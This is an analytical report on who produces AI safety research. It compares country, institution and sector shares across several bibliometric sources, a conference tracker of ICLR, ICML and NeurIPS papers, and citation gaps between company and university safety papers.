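| Named among the largest producers | Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford | Google, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford | Carnegie Mellon, Tsinghua, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
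| Leading among the highly cited | Google, Stanford, MIT | Carnegie Mellon | Tsinghua, Carnegie Mellon, Google |

The table may overstate Google's rise in 2025. The 2024 edition named the three universities only as examples of large producers, and Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported at the time that Google and Microsoft were among the biggest contributors to safety research.

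In all three sets, the United States is more prominent in safety research than in AI research generally. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's current tables for all AI research, 25% of articles have a Chinese author and 14% have a US author. Nine of the ten largest producers are Chinese. Safety makes up about 4.5% of US AI articles, 1.5% of Chinese ones and 3% of the world total.

### Why did the US share fall?

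The figures suggest that much of the one-year fall in the US share, from 40% to 30%, comes from changes in the data rather than a shift in where safety research happens. The first two editions share five of their six years. The US shares work out to about 12,000 articles in the 2024 edition and 13,500 in the 2025 edition. If the data for the shared years had not changed, only about 1,500 of the 15,000 additional articles would have had a US author, which would imply an implausibly sudden collapse in US participation in 2023.

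The 2025 edition offers little explanation. It says US authors dropped "a couple percentage points" relative to European authors among highly cited articles and cautions that the difference may not be meaningful. But the published shares show a much larger change, with the US share of those articles falling from 58% to 44% and the European share rising from 15% to 17%.

New records are one possible cause, because each source keeps adding articles from earlier years. The Emerging Technology Observatory warns that the latest two years may be materially incomplete. Retraining the safety classifier could also change the results, but the corpus's log of major changes lists no retraining of it between the two editions. An article must also pass a separate AI classifier to count as safety research, so a change to that classifier could alter the safety total too.

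The drop from 30% to 21% is easier to explain. The current tables give the United States 11,829 articles, down from about 13,500 implied by the 2025 edition. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the number, because annual US output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. But in the meantime the Emerging Technology Observatory had rebuilt the way it matches authors to institutions and countries. According to its *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, this added more than 3 million institutional affiliations across the corpus, but corrections also lowered some counts. The same update removed Web of Science, which had supplied about 7% of the publications. The project found that this loss was fairly even across regions and fields, so the new matching is the more likely cause.

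Missing affiliations also lower every country's share, because articles without a known country still count in the total. The ten leading countries in the current safety table have at most 31,796 articles between them, a maximum reached only if no article has authors from more than one of them. The remaining articles, at least 24,000 or so, come only from other countries or have no recorded country. Japan, in tenth place, has only 931 articles, so many of these 24,000 probably have no recorded country. If none of them had one, the United States would have at least 37% of the articles with a known country, compared with 21% of all articles.

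### How much does a small gap in rank mean?

MIT has 452 articles in the current tables and Stanford has 445. If 72% of MIT's articles and 74% of Stanford's were about safety, Stanford would lead by 329 to 325. Google is only five articles ahead of the Georgia Institute of Technology, so that order could change just as easily. Carnegie Mellon's lead of 58 articles over Tsinghua is harder to attribute to classification errors, but incomplete coverage of Chinese journals could account for some of it.

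The corpus also does not link parts of a large organisation to their parent, so "Google Research" and "Google Cloud Services" can count as separate institutions. The matching software is designed to recognise different names for the same employer, but it will miss some. Google fell from first place to seventh after the overhaul of this software, so the drop is weak evidence that Google published less.

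The ranking of highly cited articles is based on even smaller numbers. Tsinghua has 145, Carnegie Mellon 126 and Google 119. Stanford follows with 93, and the next four institutions have between 83 and 87. All of these institutions seem to produce a lot of highly cited safety research under the broad definition, but their exact order means little.

### Companies in the Almanac

The Almanac has a separate table of the ten companies with the most safety articles.

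| Company | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of the company's AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 363 | 7.9% |
| Microsoft | 326 | 7.0% |
| IBM | 241 | 9.0% |
| Amazon | 194 | 7.9% |
| Tencent | 162 | 4.8% |
| Alibaba | 125 | 3.4% |
| Meta | 124 | 7.1% |
| Robert Bosch | 93 | not listed |
| Nvidia | 83 | 5.1% |
| Baidu | 76 | 4.2% |

The last column gives each company's safety articles as a percentage of its total in the corresponding table for all AI research. Bosch has no percentage because it is not among the ten companies in that table. The other nine are all above the 3% for AI research as a whole, and the five highest are American. This partly reflects the higher share of safety in US AI research generally, which is 4.5%, but IBM, Google and Amazon are well above that too. Safety is therefore a fairly large part of these companies' AI research, but the percentages don't measure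 how much of the field's safety research they publish.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are not on the list, so each has no more than 76 articles under its own name. Some of DeepMind's work may count towards Google's total. Gaps in the sources may also lower Anthropic's count, since OpenAlex held no Anthropic papers when Strauss and colleagues used it. A manufacturer such as Bosch can rank above all three because the broad definition covers testing and robustness for any AI system.

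### Why a top list cannot give a sector's share

Suppose a field has 1,000 papers, each from a single institution. Two companies publish 60 papers each, three large universities publish 40 each, and 190 smaller universities publish 4 each. The two companies rank first and second and account for half of the papers from the top five institutions, but only 12% of all papers. The other 88% came from universities, most of which published too few papers to make the top five.

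The Almanac's tables have the same problem on a larger scale. The ten largest producers are credited with 4,424 articles, or about 8% of the total, and fewer if jointly written articles are counted only once. The ten leading companies are credited with at most 1,787 articles, or about 3%. The share for all companies must be higher, because smaller companies also publish and some articles lack affiliations, but the tables do not show how much higher.

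The Almanac does not publish a breakdown by sector, although the data for one largely exist. The corpus labels institutions as education, company, nonprofit or government when they appear in the Research Organization Registry. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for its OpenAlex overlay also describes a public file, updated monthly, that marks which OpenAlex publications the classifier labels as safety research. Other researchers could combine these labels with OpenAlex's institution types to calculate each sector's share under different counting rules. The results would still contain the classifier's errors, and the institutions missing from the registry might well include some of the small nonprofits that matter in this field.

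### A much smaller count from Scopus

*Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) analysed 608 Scopus documents from 1995 to June 2025 that used the phrase "AI safety" or "safe AI" in their title, abstract or keywords. The Almanac counted about 90 times as many articles over a shorter period.

In their ranking, the University of Louisville and the University of Oxford share first place with 25 documents each, followed by Carnegie Mellon with 17 and Berkeley with 16. MIT has only 8. Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Georgia Tech and Microsoft, all in the Almanac's current top ten, are not among the twenty institutions listed.

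The corpus is so small that one productive researcher can put a university at the top. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at Louisville, has 25 documents in the dataset, the same number as the university, so Louisville's first place probably reflects his work alone. Louisville's engineering school has its own entry, with 16 documents that presumably overlap with the university's. Google and DeepMind also have separate entries near the bottom of the list, with 7 documents each. Together they could have up to 14, which would put them sixth.

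The search favors institutions whose researchers call their work "AI safety". A paper on the robustness of image classifiers would count in the Almanac but not here, unless it used one of the two phrases. This may be why the United Kingdom has 19% of the Scopus documents and only 4% of the Almanac's articles, though missing countries also lower the Almanac figure. The search can also return irrelevant documents, such as a review of ways to estimate the state of aircraft batteries, which is among the twenty most cited.

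Azmi and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Scopus could overlook influential sources. All 608 documents come from conference proceedings, journals, books, book series or a trade journal, so the corpus excludes preprints and reports published only on an organisation's website. It also contains very little from the main machine-learning conferences. The search found only 17 NeurIPS papers, while Roytburg and Miller kept 1,038 safety and ethics papers from that conference. Scopus does cover NeurIPS, so the two search phrases probably explain most of the gap.

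## How have the shares changed over time?

No one seems to have published yearly figures for the shares of AI safety papers that come from universities, companies and nonprofits. The closest substitute is a tracker of three large machine-learning conferences, released in 2026. Papers linked to well-known safety organisations, including the frontier labs, rose from 5 in 2019 to 150 in 2026, but their share of the safety papers at these conferences fell from 5 in 9 to about 1 in 6. Most of the growth therefore came from researchers with no recorded link to those organisations. Many of them probably work at universities, but the tracker does not check this.

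Two counts from 2020 cover earlier years, but they are useful mainly as history because they measured different things from the tracker and from each other.

### Two counts from 2020

In *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found that research had grown considerably since 2015, with interpretability contributing the most, and that AI policy had hardly any papers before 2018. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work from 1985 to 2019 on eleven topics, including AI ethics, AI policy, fairness, interpretability and value alignment. They adjusted their queries in Scopus until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant.

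They counted papers by topic, journal and technique but not by affiliation, so their data cannot show who wrote the papers. Their definition was also very broad. The five journals with the most technical safety papers published 1,039, led by *Expert Systems with Applications* with 249. Common keywords included decision trees (1,017 papers) and fuzzy systems (929). People can often read the rules of these older techniques directly, which is presumably why a search for interpretability found so many papers on them. Most of this work probably has little to do with the risks that concern frontier labs.

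Riedel and Deibel (2020) used a much narrower definition in their *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. They built the database partly to help donors compare organisations that work on TAI safety. They included papers that were directly motivated by the challenge of making TAI go well, contributed substantially to meeting it, and addressed other researchers. Papers did not need peer review. They excluded papers that researchers would probably have written anyway, which ruled out most work on adversarial examples.

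Riedel and Deibel tried to cover nearly all work from 2016 onwards for only 17 "safety organisations". By our count, six of these were university centres, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. Two were the frontier labs DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other nine were nonprofits, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The database held about 360 papers, books and reports from these organisations, plus about 570 other items, including blog posts and older work, that they collected less systematically.

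A paper was linked to an organisation if an author listed the organisation as an affiliation or the paper acknowledged its funding. In the totals by organisation, all organisations linked to a paper shared its credit equally, so a university centre that supplied four authors and a nonprofit that gave a small grant would each get half a paper. The largest contributors to technical research were two university centres, CHAI and FHI, and two frontier labs, DeepMind and OpenAI.

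### An unexplained drop in 2020

The 17 organisations produced 73 of the 92 technical safety papers in the database for 2019 (79%) and 50 of the 82 for 2020 (61%). (Technical research covers the design and understanding of AI systems, as opposed to forecasting, policy and strategy.) Papers from everyone else rose from 19 to 32.

This looks like an early sign of the trend in the conference tracker, but the evidence is weak. Riedel and Deibel released the database in December 2020, before some organisations had listed their latest papers. They also suggest that the pandemic may have reduced output, since most of the drop was in conference papers. Neither explanation accounts for why policy and strategy research did not fall too. With blog posts included, the technical count rises from 125 to 161, but blog posts are usually smaller pieces of work than papers, and Riedel and Deibel collected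 them haphazardly. They say they do not understand the drop and warn against drawing strong conclusions from it.

Their dating rule should have raised the count for 2020. They dated a preprint by its first appearance but changed the date once a journal or conference published it. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper available since at least 2017, therefore counts under 2020. Because later publication can move papers out of a given year, even the earlier counts were not final.

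### Why the early database favours safety organisations

The figures of 79% and 61% also depend on how Riedel and Deibel found papers. They asked the 17 organisations for lists of publications, and almost all replied. For everyone else they relied mainly on review articles and existing bibliographies, so papers by a doctoral student with no link to a listed organisation could easily be missing.

A machine-learning researcher gave an example in the comments on the post. The database included AugMix, a paper on making image classifiers robust, but left out another robustness paper from the same year that had the same first author and four times as many citations. He said the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. Riedel replied that the bias was towards safety organisations, especially small ones, because they tended to answer email.

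Riedel also thought the missing paper was borderline, since it would probably have existed without any concern about TAI. The researcher objected that about half of the included DeepMind papers would then have to be excluded too, because they covered almost identical topics. Riedel agreed that he would drop most of them. A count by sector will overstate a company's share if the company's reputation makes its robustness papers look like safety research while similar university papers look like ordinary machine learning.

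*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* makes the related argument that early estimates of the field's size were too low because they ignored relevant work outside organisations close to effective altruism, a movement that has supported much research on catastrophic risks from AI. One estimate put spending at $9.09 million but left out anyone working on verification, auditing or transparency "for other reasons". The size of the underestimate depends on how much of the omitted academic work one considers useful for safety.

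### Safety papers at three conferences, 2019–2026

The conference tracker starts with papers instead of organisations. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted at the main conferences of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: safety, ethics and fairness, general capabilities, or a class that combines truthfulness, reliability and explainability. Safety here means roughly the narrow definition, focused on frontier systems and misalignment. The model classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as safety.

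| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

NeurIPS 2026 has not taken place yet, so the year's final count will be higher. The share is better than the count for comparison with earlier years because the three conferences have had similar shares of safety papers.

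Silva and Oduro found almost the same growth at ten conferences, including these three. The agreement is reassuring, but the two counts are not fully independent. Both used narrow definitions and DeepSeek models, and papers from these three conferences make up about 59% of Silva and Oduro's corpus.

Adversarial robustness was the largest research area from 2020 to 2022, but as the field grew, interpretability overtook it in 2023. Over the whole period, there are 657 papers on interpretability, 457 on alignment training, 298 on adversarial robustness and 286 on red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave. Some topics closely associated with safety organisations hardly appear. Only 34 papers are about scheming and deception, and 9 are about control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is untrustworthy.

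### How the tracker finds organisations

The team behind the tracker then ran a second search on the full texts of the safety papers. It has three steps:

1. Software looks for the names of selected safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders on the first page and in the acknowledgments.
2. A language model checks whether each match is an affiliation, an acknowledgment or only a passing mention.
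3. The model chooses a primary organisation, the one it presumes to have led the work.

The search linked about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers with retrievable texts to at least one name on the list. We call these 600 or so the tracked papers. The figure is a lower bound because the search can miss details such as a mentor thanked in an appendix.

Tracked papers are not the same as company or nonprofit papers. A paper that acknowledges a grant from Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, is tracked even if all its authors work at universities, while a paper written entirely inside a company is untracked if that company is not on the list. Untracked papers could come from universities, unlisted companies, government bodies or new nonprofits.

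The tracker's published results do not count university affiliations, because the search covers only names on the list. The sector of papers outside the list is therefore unknown. The tracker's data and code are public, so others could compare the papers' first pages with a registry of universities.

### A rising number and a falling share

In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers (56%) had a link to a listed organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable texts (16%) had one. The team could not retrieve another 45 papers from 2026, whose titles had changed between the initial and final versions. Even if all 45 had such a link, the 2026 share would be only about 20%.

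The year 2019 is a very poor starting point because one more or one fewer tracked paper would have changed its share by 11 percentage points. But the share seems to have fallen even if 2019 is excluded. If the total of about 600 uses the same definition as the yearly figures, about 445 of the 1,320 safety papers the conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025 were tracked, or about a third. The 2026 share would then be roughly half the 2020–2025 average. The team's description of the share as "slightly shrinking" seems an understatement.

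The number of tracked papers grew by 145 between 2019 and 2026, while the number of other papers with retrievable texts grew by 800. This supports the team's conclusion that most of the growth has come from outside the listed organisations. Those organisations could publish more every year and still lose share to a faster-growing field, so a smaller share does not mean that they lost interest in safety or reduced their research.

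As in Silva and Oduro's count, some of the newcomers may be groups that switched from older systems to language models. Many of these groups would have no link to a safety organisation, so their arrival would lower the tracked share.

The team's choice of which organisations to list could distort the trend in either direction. If the team missed organisations founded recently, the fall is partly an artefact. If it missed older organisations that have since closed, the early share was higher than the tracker shows, and the true fall was larger. Finding out would require checking a sample of untracked papers from each year.

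### Two rankings of the same papers

The tracker ranks organisations by lead attribution and by the number of papers on which their researchers appear. Under lead attribution, MATS comes first with 48 papers, followed by Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Under the second method, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51, and the team concludes that the industry labs dominate.

DeepMind researchers took part in 107 papers but led only 42, by the tracker's judgement. The other 65 would include papers led by university groups or by fellows whom DeepMind researchers mentored and joined as co-authors. DeepMind ranks first or third depending on whether we count the papers it took part in or the papers it led.

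But the tracker did not apply the lead rule equally. It counts a company as the primary organisation only if the company's authors led the paper, so a single DeepMind co-author among university authors is not enough. The team says it was intentionally laxer with organisations that are not companies, and that it credited some papers to Mila because Mila members had co-authored or mentored them.

Fellowship programmes get a further advantage, because MATS can be the primary organisation even if it appears only in the acknowledgments. It is reasonable to credit programmes that organise research but employ few of the authors, since ordinary affiliation counts overlook this role. But it means MATS's 48 measures something different from DeepMind's 42. The gaps between the top three are also small enough that the tracker's estimated 10% of missed affiliations could change their order. The ranking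 of lead organisations is therefore weak evidence that nonprofits lead more safety papers than frontier labs do.

Based on the participation figures, the frontier labs Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together appear on between 107 and 232 papers in this corpus. The total is 107 if every OpenAI and Anthropic paper also has a DeepMind author, and 232 if no paper has authors from more than one of the labs. This range is about 5% to 10% of the safety papers with retrievable texts, or slightly more after allowing for missed affiliations. The labs can therefore dominate the list of safety organisations and still have no author on about nine in ten safety papers at these conferences. The share for all companies would be higher.

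### Funding credits

The tracker also counts funders named in the acknowledgments. Open Philanthropy appears in 120 papers, about 5% of those with retrievable texts. The next two philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8.

These credits show that one funder is much more prominent than the other safety philanthropies, but not how much it paid. A grant that covered a student's travel and one that covered a whole project would each count once. We also cannot compare the 120 papers with the labs' totals to see whether philanthropy or industry supports more safety research, since the same paper can have an OpenAI author and an Open Philanthropy grant. General public research funders may well support many of the untracked papers, which a list of safety funders would not show.

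### Sector shares in AI research as a whole

Researchers have tracked paper affiliations over time for AI in general, but a similar series is missing for AI safety. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration (2026)* sorts AI preprints into academic, industry, mixed and unknown affiliations, partly by authors' email addresses. Academic papers remain the largest group, while the numbers of industry and mixed papers have grown steadily. The total number of preprints has grown especially fast since 2023.

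Papers with unknown affiliations have also become more common, which can bias a trend. If 70 of 100 papers are academic in both an earlier and a later year, but the software cannot read the affiliations on 10 of those 70 in the later year, the academic share appears to fall from 70% to 60%. The study's manual checks of sampled unknown papers showed that most reflected gaps in the metadata, not hidden industry research. Mixed papers made up a growing part of the unknown group, perhaps because complex bylines are harder for software to read.

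*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research (2026)* counted empirical papers with at least one industry author at five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found that their share had recently declined. This is compatible with the growth in industry preprints, since a sector can publish more papers and still have a smaller share. Companies may also have moved some work away from conferences.

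The funding data suggest the same trend but cover a shorter period. Gnewuch and colleagues found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences that acknowledged industry funding fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. A two-point change over two years could easily reverse, and most of the growth in safety papers came later.

These results make it plausible that the company share of safety papers at conferences has fallen too, but they cannot establish it. Safety is a small part of AI research, so its trend could differ from the general one. For example, a company that publishes fewer papers on new model designs might still publish its safety work.

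### Why the early and late figures do not form one curve

The 2020 database and the conference tracker use different methods. That difference could explain much of the fall in the safety organisations' share when the two sources are combined, from 79% in 2019 to 61% in 2020 and 16% in 2026.

| | 2020 database | Conference tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Types of publication | Papers, preprints, books and reports | Main-conference papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS |
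| Test for safety | Concern about TAI motivated the work | A language model judges the title and abstract |
| Way of finding organisations' papers | Mainly lists from 17 organisations | Search of full texts for selected names |
| Papers in 2019 | 92 (technical only) | 9 |
| Papers in 2020 | 82 (technical only) | 26 |
| Linked to a listed organisation or funder in 2019 | 73 (79%) | 5 (56%) |

Statisticians can sometimes join two overlapping series by rescaling one to match the other, but the ratio between the database's and the tracker's counts is too unstable for that. The database found about ten times as many papers as the tracker in 2019 and about three times as many in 2020, as its count fell by 10 papers and the tracker's rose by 17. Using 2019 rather than 2020 to rescale would change the result by a factor of three.

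Adding Juric and colleagues' count would make the problem worse, because it has no data on organisations and includes thousands of papers that the other two counts would probably exclude. A consistent series would need one definition of safety, the same venues in every year and a recorded sector for every author, including those outside the well-known safety organisations. The tracker already supplies the first two for 2019 to 2026, apart from the missing NeurIPS papers.

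## Are company papers cited more than university papers?

In generative AI, papers from five leading companies average about three and a half times as many citations as papers from six leading US universities. The gap seems about as large for safety papers. Both results come from Strauss and colleagues, who seem to be the only researchers to have compared citations to company and university safety research. However, a few famous papers account for much of the companies' lead, and the comparison does not adjust for the papers' ages.

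### How the sample was built

The sample runs from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies are Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google and DeepMind combined), Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities are Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington.

Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex for papers from these institutions whose title or abstract contains a term such as "language model", "GPT", "transformer" or "generative model". They added papers from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, partly using a list that Delaney, Guest and Williams had compiled for a 2024 review of safety research at AI companies. They did not collect papers from Meta's website, which they think probably led them to underestimate the companies' impact. After removing duplicates, they had 9,439 papers.

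A paper from OpenAlex had to match a search term to be included, but anything that Anthropic or OpenAI published on its website as research counted, including blog posts. The only exceptions were system cards (documents that describe a model and its safety tests), product promotions and posts that repeated a paper. Blog posts probably attract fewer citations than papers, so including them may have lowered the two companies' averages.

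The universities' average may also be too low. The search covered every department, so it would match papers on electrical transformers, as well as hospital studies that test a chatbot on exam questions. The university papers are therefore probably a more varied group than the company papers, and some come from fields where papers receive fewer citations.

To find the safety papers, Strauss and colleagues kept every paper that contained at least one of 23 terms, such as "alignment", "oversight", "evaluation" and "control". About half the papers passed. A language model then classified whether each of these concerned safety or reliability, based on its title and abstract, which left 1,178. It also put each paper into one of eight categories. The working paper names three OpenAI models in connection with this work and reports no comparison with human labels, so the error rate is unknown.

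The broad definition of safety covers any work that identifies or reduces harms from AI or makes models more reliable, before or after release. The alignment category includes making systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", so a paper on making a chatbot more useful can count as safety research.

### How many safety papers?

The table gives the number of papers from each group under two counting rules. The last column is the companies' share of the papers in that row.

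| | Universities | Companies | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, unadjusted | 795 | 383 | 33% |
| Safety papers, fractional | 438 | 255 | 37% |
| Other generative AI papers, unadjusted | 6,104 | 2,157 | 26% |
| Other generative AI papers, fractional | 3,140 | 1,272 | 29% |

Strauss and colleagues label the last two rows "All Generative AI", but the sums show that these rows leave out the safety papers. The unadjusted figures for the two groups, 6,104 and 2,157, add up to 8,261, and adding the 1,178 safety papers gives 9,439. The fractional figures also leave out the safety papers. Adding them gives 3,578 for the universities and 1,527 for the companies, the totals that the working paper uses for all generative AI in its citation results.

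This affects the estimate of how much of each group's research is about safety. With the right denominators and fractional counting, safety makes up 16.7% of the companies' generative AI papers (255 of 1,527) and 12.2% of the universities' (438 of 3,578). Taking the labels literally would give 20% and 14%.

Fractional counting slightly raises the companies' share of the safety papers because it removes 45% of the universities' credit but only 33% of the companies'. Company researchers must therefore make up a larger part of the author lists on their papers than university researchers do on theirs. The fractional figures depend on assigning each author one affiliation, and the working paper does not explain which institution gets the credit when an author lists two of the eleven, such as Stanford and Google.

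Some papers in the unadjusted figures must have authors from both groups, yet the two groups' counts, 795 and 383, add up to exactly 1,178. Either Strauss and colleagues assigned each joint paper to one group, or they counted joint papers twice in the total.

The sample has no nonprofits and only six universities, so neither 33% nor 37% is the companies' share of all safety research. Within the sample, Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any of the six universities, but the other four companies did not publish unusually many.

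### Citations to all generative AI papers

Strauss and colleagues divide citations in the same way as papers. If w is an institution's share of a paper's authors and c is the paper's number of citations, then the institution's average is

mean = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

over all n papers. If one of a paper's ten authors is at Stanford and the paper has 1,000 citations, Stanford gets 100 citations and 0.1 of a paper. The citation counts come from Google Scholar.

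| Institution | Papers (fractional) | Citations | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| University of Washington | 433 | 13,010 | 30 |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| Berkeley | 421 | 9,705 | 23 |
| MIT | 607 | 12,276 | 20 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
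| New York University | 411 | 7,136 | 17 |
| **All five companies** | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| **All six universities** | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

These figures cover all generative AI research, of which safety is only a small part. Every company has a higher citation average than every university, but Microsoft is barely ahead of the University of Washington. The companies differ far more than the universities do. OpenAI's average is nearly nine times Microsoft's, while the highest university average is less than twice the lowest. Company affiliation alone does not seem to be enough to attract many citations.

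Google DeepMind accounts for 58% of the companies' citations and has more than any four of the universities combined. But the gap in the averages would exist without it, since the other four companies have a mean of about 90 citations.

### Citations to safety papers

Strauss and colleagues show citations for safety research alone in a bar chart, again with fractional counting. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more than any of the six universities. The numbers printed on the bars add up to about 6,800 for Anthropic, 5,500 for OpenAI and 5,300 for Google DeepMind. The University of Washington has the most of the universities, with over 3,000. The true totals are slightly higher, because the chart doesn't print numbers for categories with fewer than 150 citations.

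The working paper does not give average citations for safety papers, but the chart allows a rough estimate. The printed numbers add up to a little over 20,000 citations for the companies' 255 papers and about 9,000 for the universities' 438. That is about 80 and 20 citations per paper, close to the averages for generative AI as a whole. The missing small categories could raise the universities' average to about 30 at most, so the companies would still be well ahead.

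Anthropic's position changes most between the two populations. Across all generative AI, it has fewer citations than every university except New York University, but it leads in safety. More than four-fifths of its citations are to safety papers, compared with about 8% of Google DeepMind's. A statement about "company research" can therefore be mostly about Google when it covers all generative AI, and largely about Anthropic and OpenAI when it covers only safety.

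### The regression on the top 1%

Companies might get more citations only because they work on more popular topics. To test this, Strauss and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The outcome here is whether a paper is among the 1% with the most citations. Their model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + βₛ + γ_g + δₛ,g

where p is the probability and p / (1 − p) is the odds. The term βₛ is the effect of the paper's topic, meaning one of the eight safety categories or "not safety". The term γ_g is the effect of the group, company or university, and δₛ,g allows the effect of the group to differ from topic to topic.

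The paper reports that the probability rises from below 1–2% for university papers to as much as 9% for company papers, "or 4.5x increase in the odds". The 4.5 looks like a ratio of probabilities (9% divided by 2%), whereas the odds would rise by a factor of about 4.8. This difference is minor. A more important limitation is that 9% seems to be the upper end of a range. The model allows a different company effect for each topic, so no single ratio describes all topics.

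The regression has enough terms to fit every combination of topic and group separately, so each estimate is just the share of papers in that combination that reached the top 1%. If 9 out of 100 company papers on alignment reached the top 1%, the estimate would be 9%. This is a reasonable way to compare papers on the same topic, but it does not adjust for a paper's age, its team size or whether it introduced a widely used model.

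Some of the estimates must also rest on very few papers. The top 1% of 9,439 papers is about 94, and the model divides these among up to 18 combinations of topic and group. The working paper gives no confidence intervals. It also treats missing values as zeros, so it would class a well-known paper with no recorded citation count as uncited.

### How much depends on a few papers

At least one very famous paper seems to be missing in this way. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues' *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions using people's ratings of its answers. Strauss and colleagues note that it has about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors, but seems to be absent from their data. The data do include an earlier version, with no citations.

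The next table shows how the figures would change if we assigned those 13,000 citations to the earlier version. For the safety row, we assume the paper counts as alignment research, as Strauss and colleagues describe it.

| | As published | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's citations, all generative AI | 17,709 | about 30,700 |
| OpenAI's mean, all generative AI | 278 | about 480 |
| OpenAI's citations, safety only | about 5,500 | about 18,500 |
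| Mean of the five companies, all generative AI | 78 | about 87 |

If the ranking counted citations, Anthropic would lose first place in safety by a wide margin. The InstructGPT paper alone probably has more citations than the safety papers of all six universities combined.

The omission makes the companies' lead look smaller than it is, so it does not undermine the finding that they have more citations in total. But it shows that a mean can be a poor guide to the typical paper. Suppose a company publishes 64 papers, one with 13,000 citations and the other 63 with 20 each. The mean is about 223, ten times the universities' mean of 22, although all but one of the company's papers have fewer than 22 citations. The median, the value for the paper in the middle of the ranking, is 20.

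Strauss and colleagues do not publish medians, so we cannot tell whether a typical company paper gets more citations than a typical university paper. We cannot tell from the regression either, because it concerns only the top 1%.

### The same gap in AI research generally

Evidence from AI research overall suggests that the advantage extends beyond a handful of famous papers. Gnewuch and colleagues examined how many papers at ten leading AI conferences became highly cited, using the h5-index. A conference has an h5-index of 200 if 200 of its papers from the past five years have at least 200 citations each, and no larger number meets the same condition. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with no recorded funding.

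These figures are based on funding, not affiliation, so the 2% group may include papers written entirely inside companies. If so, the comparison could understate the advantage of company research. But companies may choose to fund academics who are already highly cited, in which case some of the advantage would have existed without the money.

*Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two earlier studies that used affiliations and reached similar results. One found that AI papers with company authors scored higher on several measures of impact, especially when all the authors worked at companies. The other found that papers involving companies had significantly more citations, and more attention online, than papers by academics alone. Giziński and colleagues also found that papers linked to large technology companies got a disproportionate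 number of citations. But according to Gnewuch and colleagues' summary of that work, the most influential papers came from collaborations between companies and universities, not from companies alone. The evidence consistently links company authors to more citations, but it is mixed on whether university co-authors add to the effect.

### Older papers have had more time

A paper from 2020 has had years longer to collect citations than one from 2024. If every paper gained 20 citations a year, a group whose papers averaged four years old would have a mean of 80 citations, and a group whose papers were one year old would have a mean of 20. The age difference alone would produce exactly the gap in safety citations, without any difference in quality or fame.

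The real difference in age is unlikely to be that large, since both groups' papers come from the same five years or so, but it could explain part of the gap. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, which would make its papers older on average, although several of the universities also published less.

The usual way to correct for a paper's age is to compare it only with others from the same year, as the Research Almanac does when it identifies the most highly cited tenth of safety articles. About 33% of Google's safety articles are in that tenth, compared with 25% of Tsinghua's, 21% of Stanford's and 20% of Carnegie Mellon's. This supports the view that Google's safety papers attract more citations for their age, but Google's rate is only about 1.6 times that of the two American universities. The Almanac uses a much broader set of papers. It also counts how many pass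 a threshold, so a paper with 13,000 citations has no more effect than one that just qualifies.

### Models, fame and types of paper

Many people cite a paper because they use something it introduced. Researchers who adapt a publicly available language model, for example, normally cite the paper that describes it, whatever their own research is about. Companies have released many of the most widely used models, so their papers receive many of these citations. Strauss and colleagues exclude system cards, which removes some of these citations, but research papers that introduce a model remain in their data.

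Companies can also do research that outsiders cannot, because they have far more computing power and can study their own models before release. If this lets them produce more useful results, the extra citations reflect a real contribution, but a university group with the same computing power and access might have written an equally influential paper.

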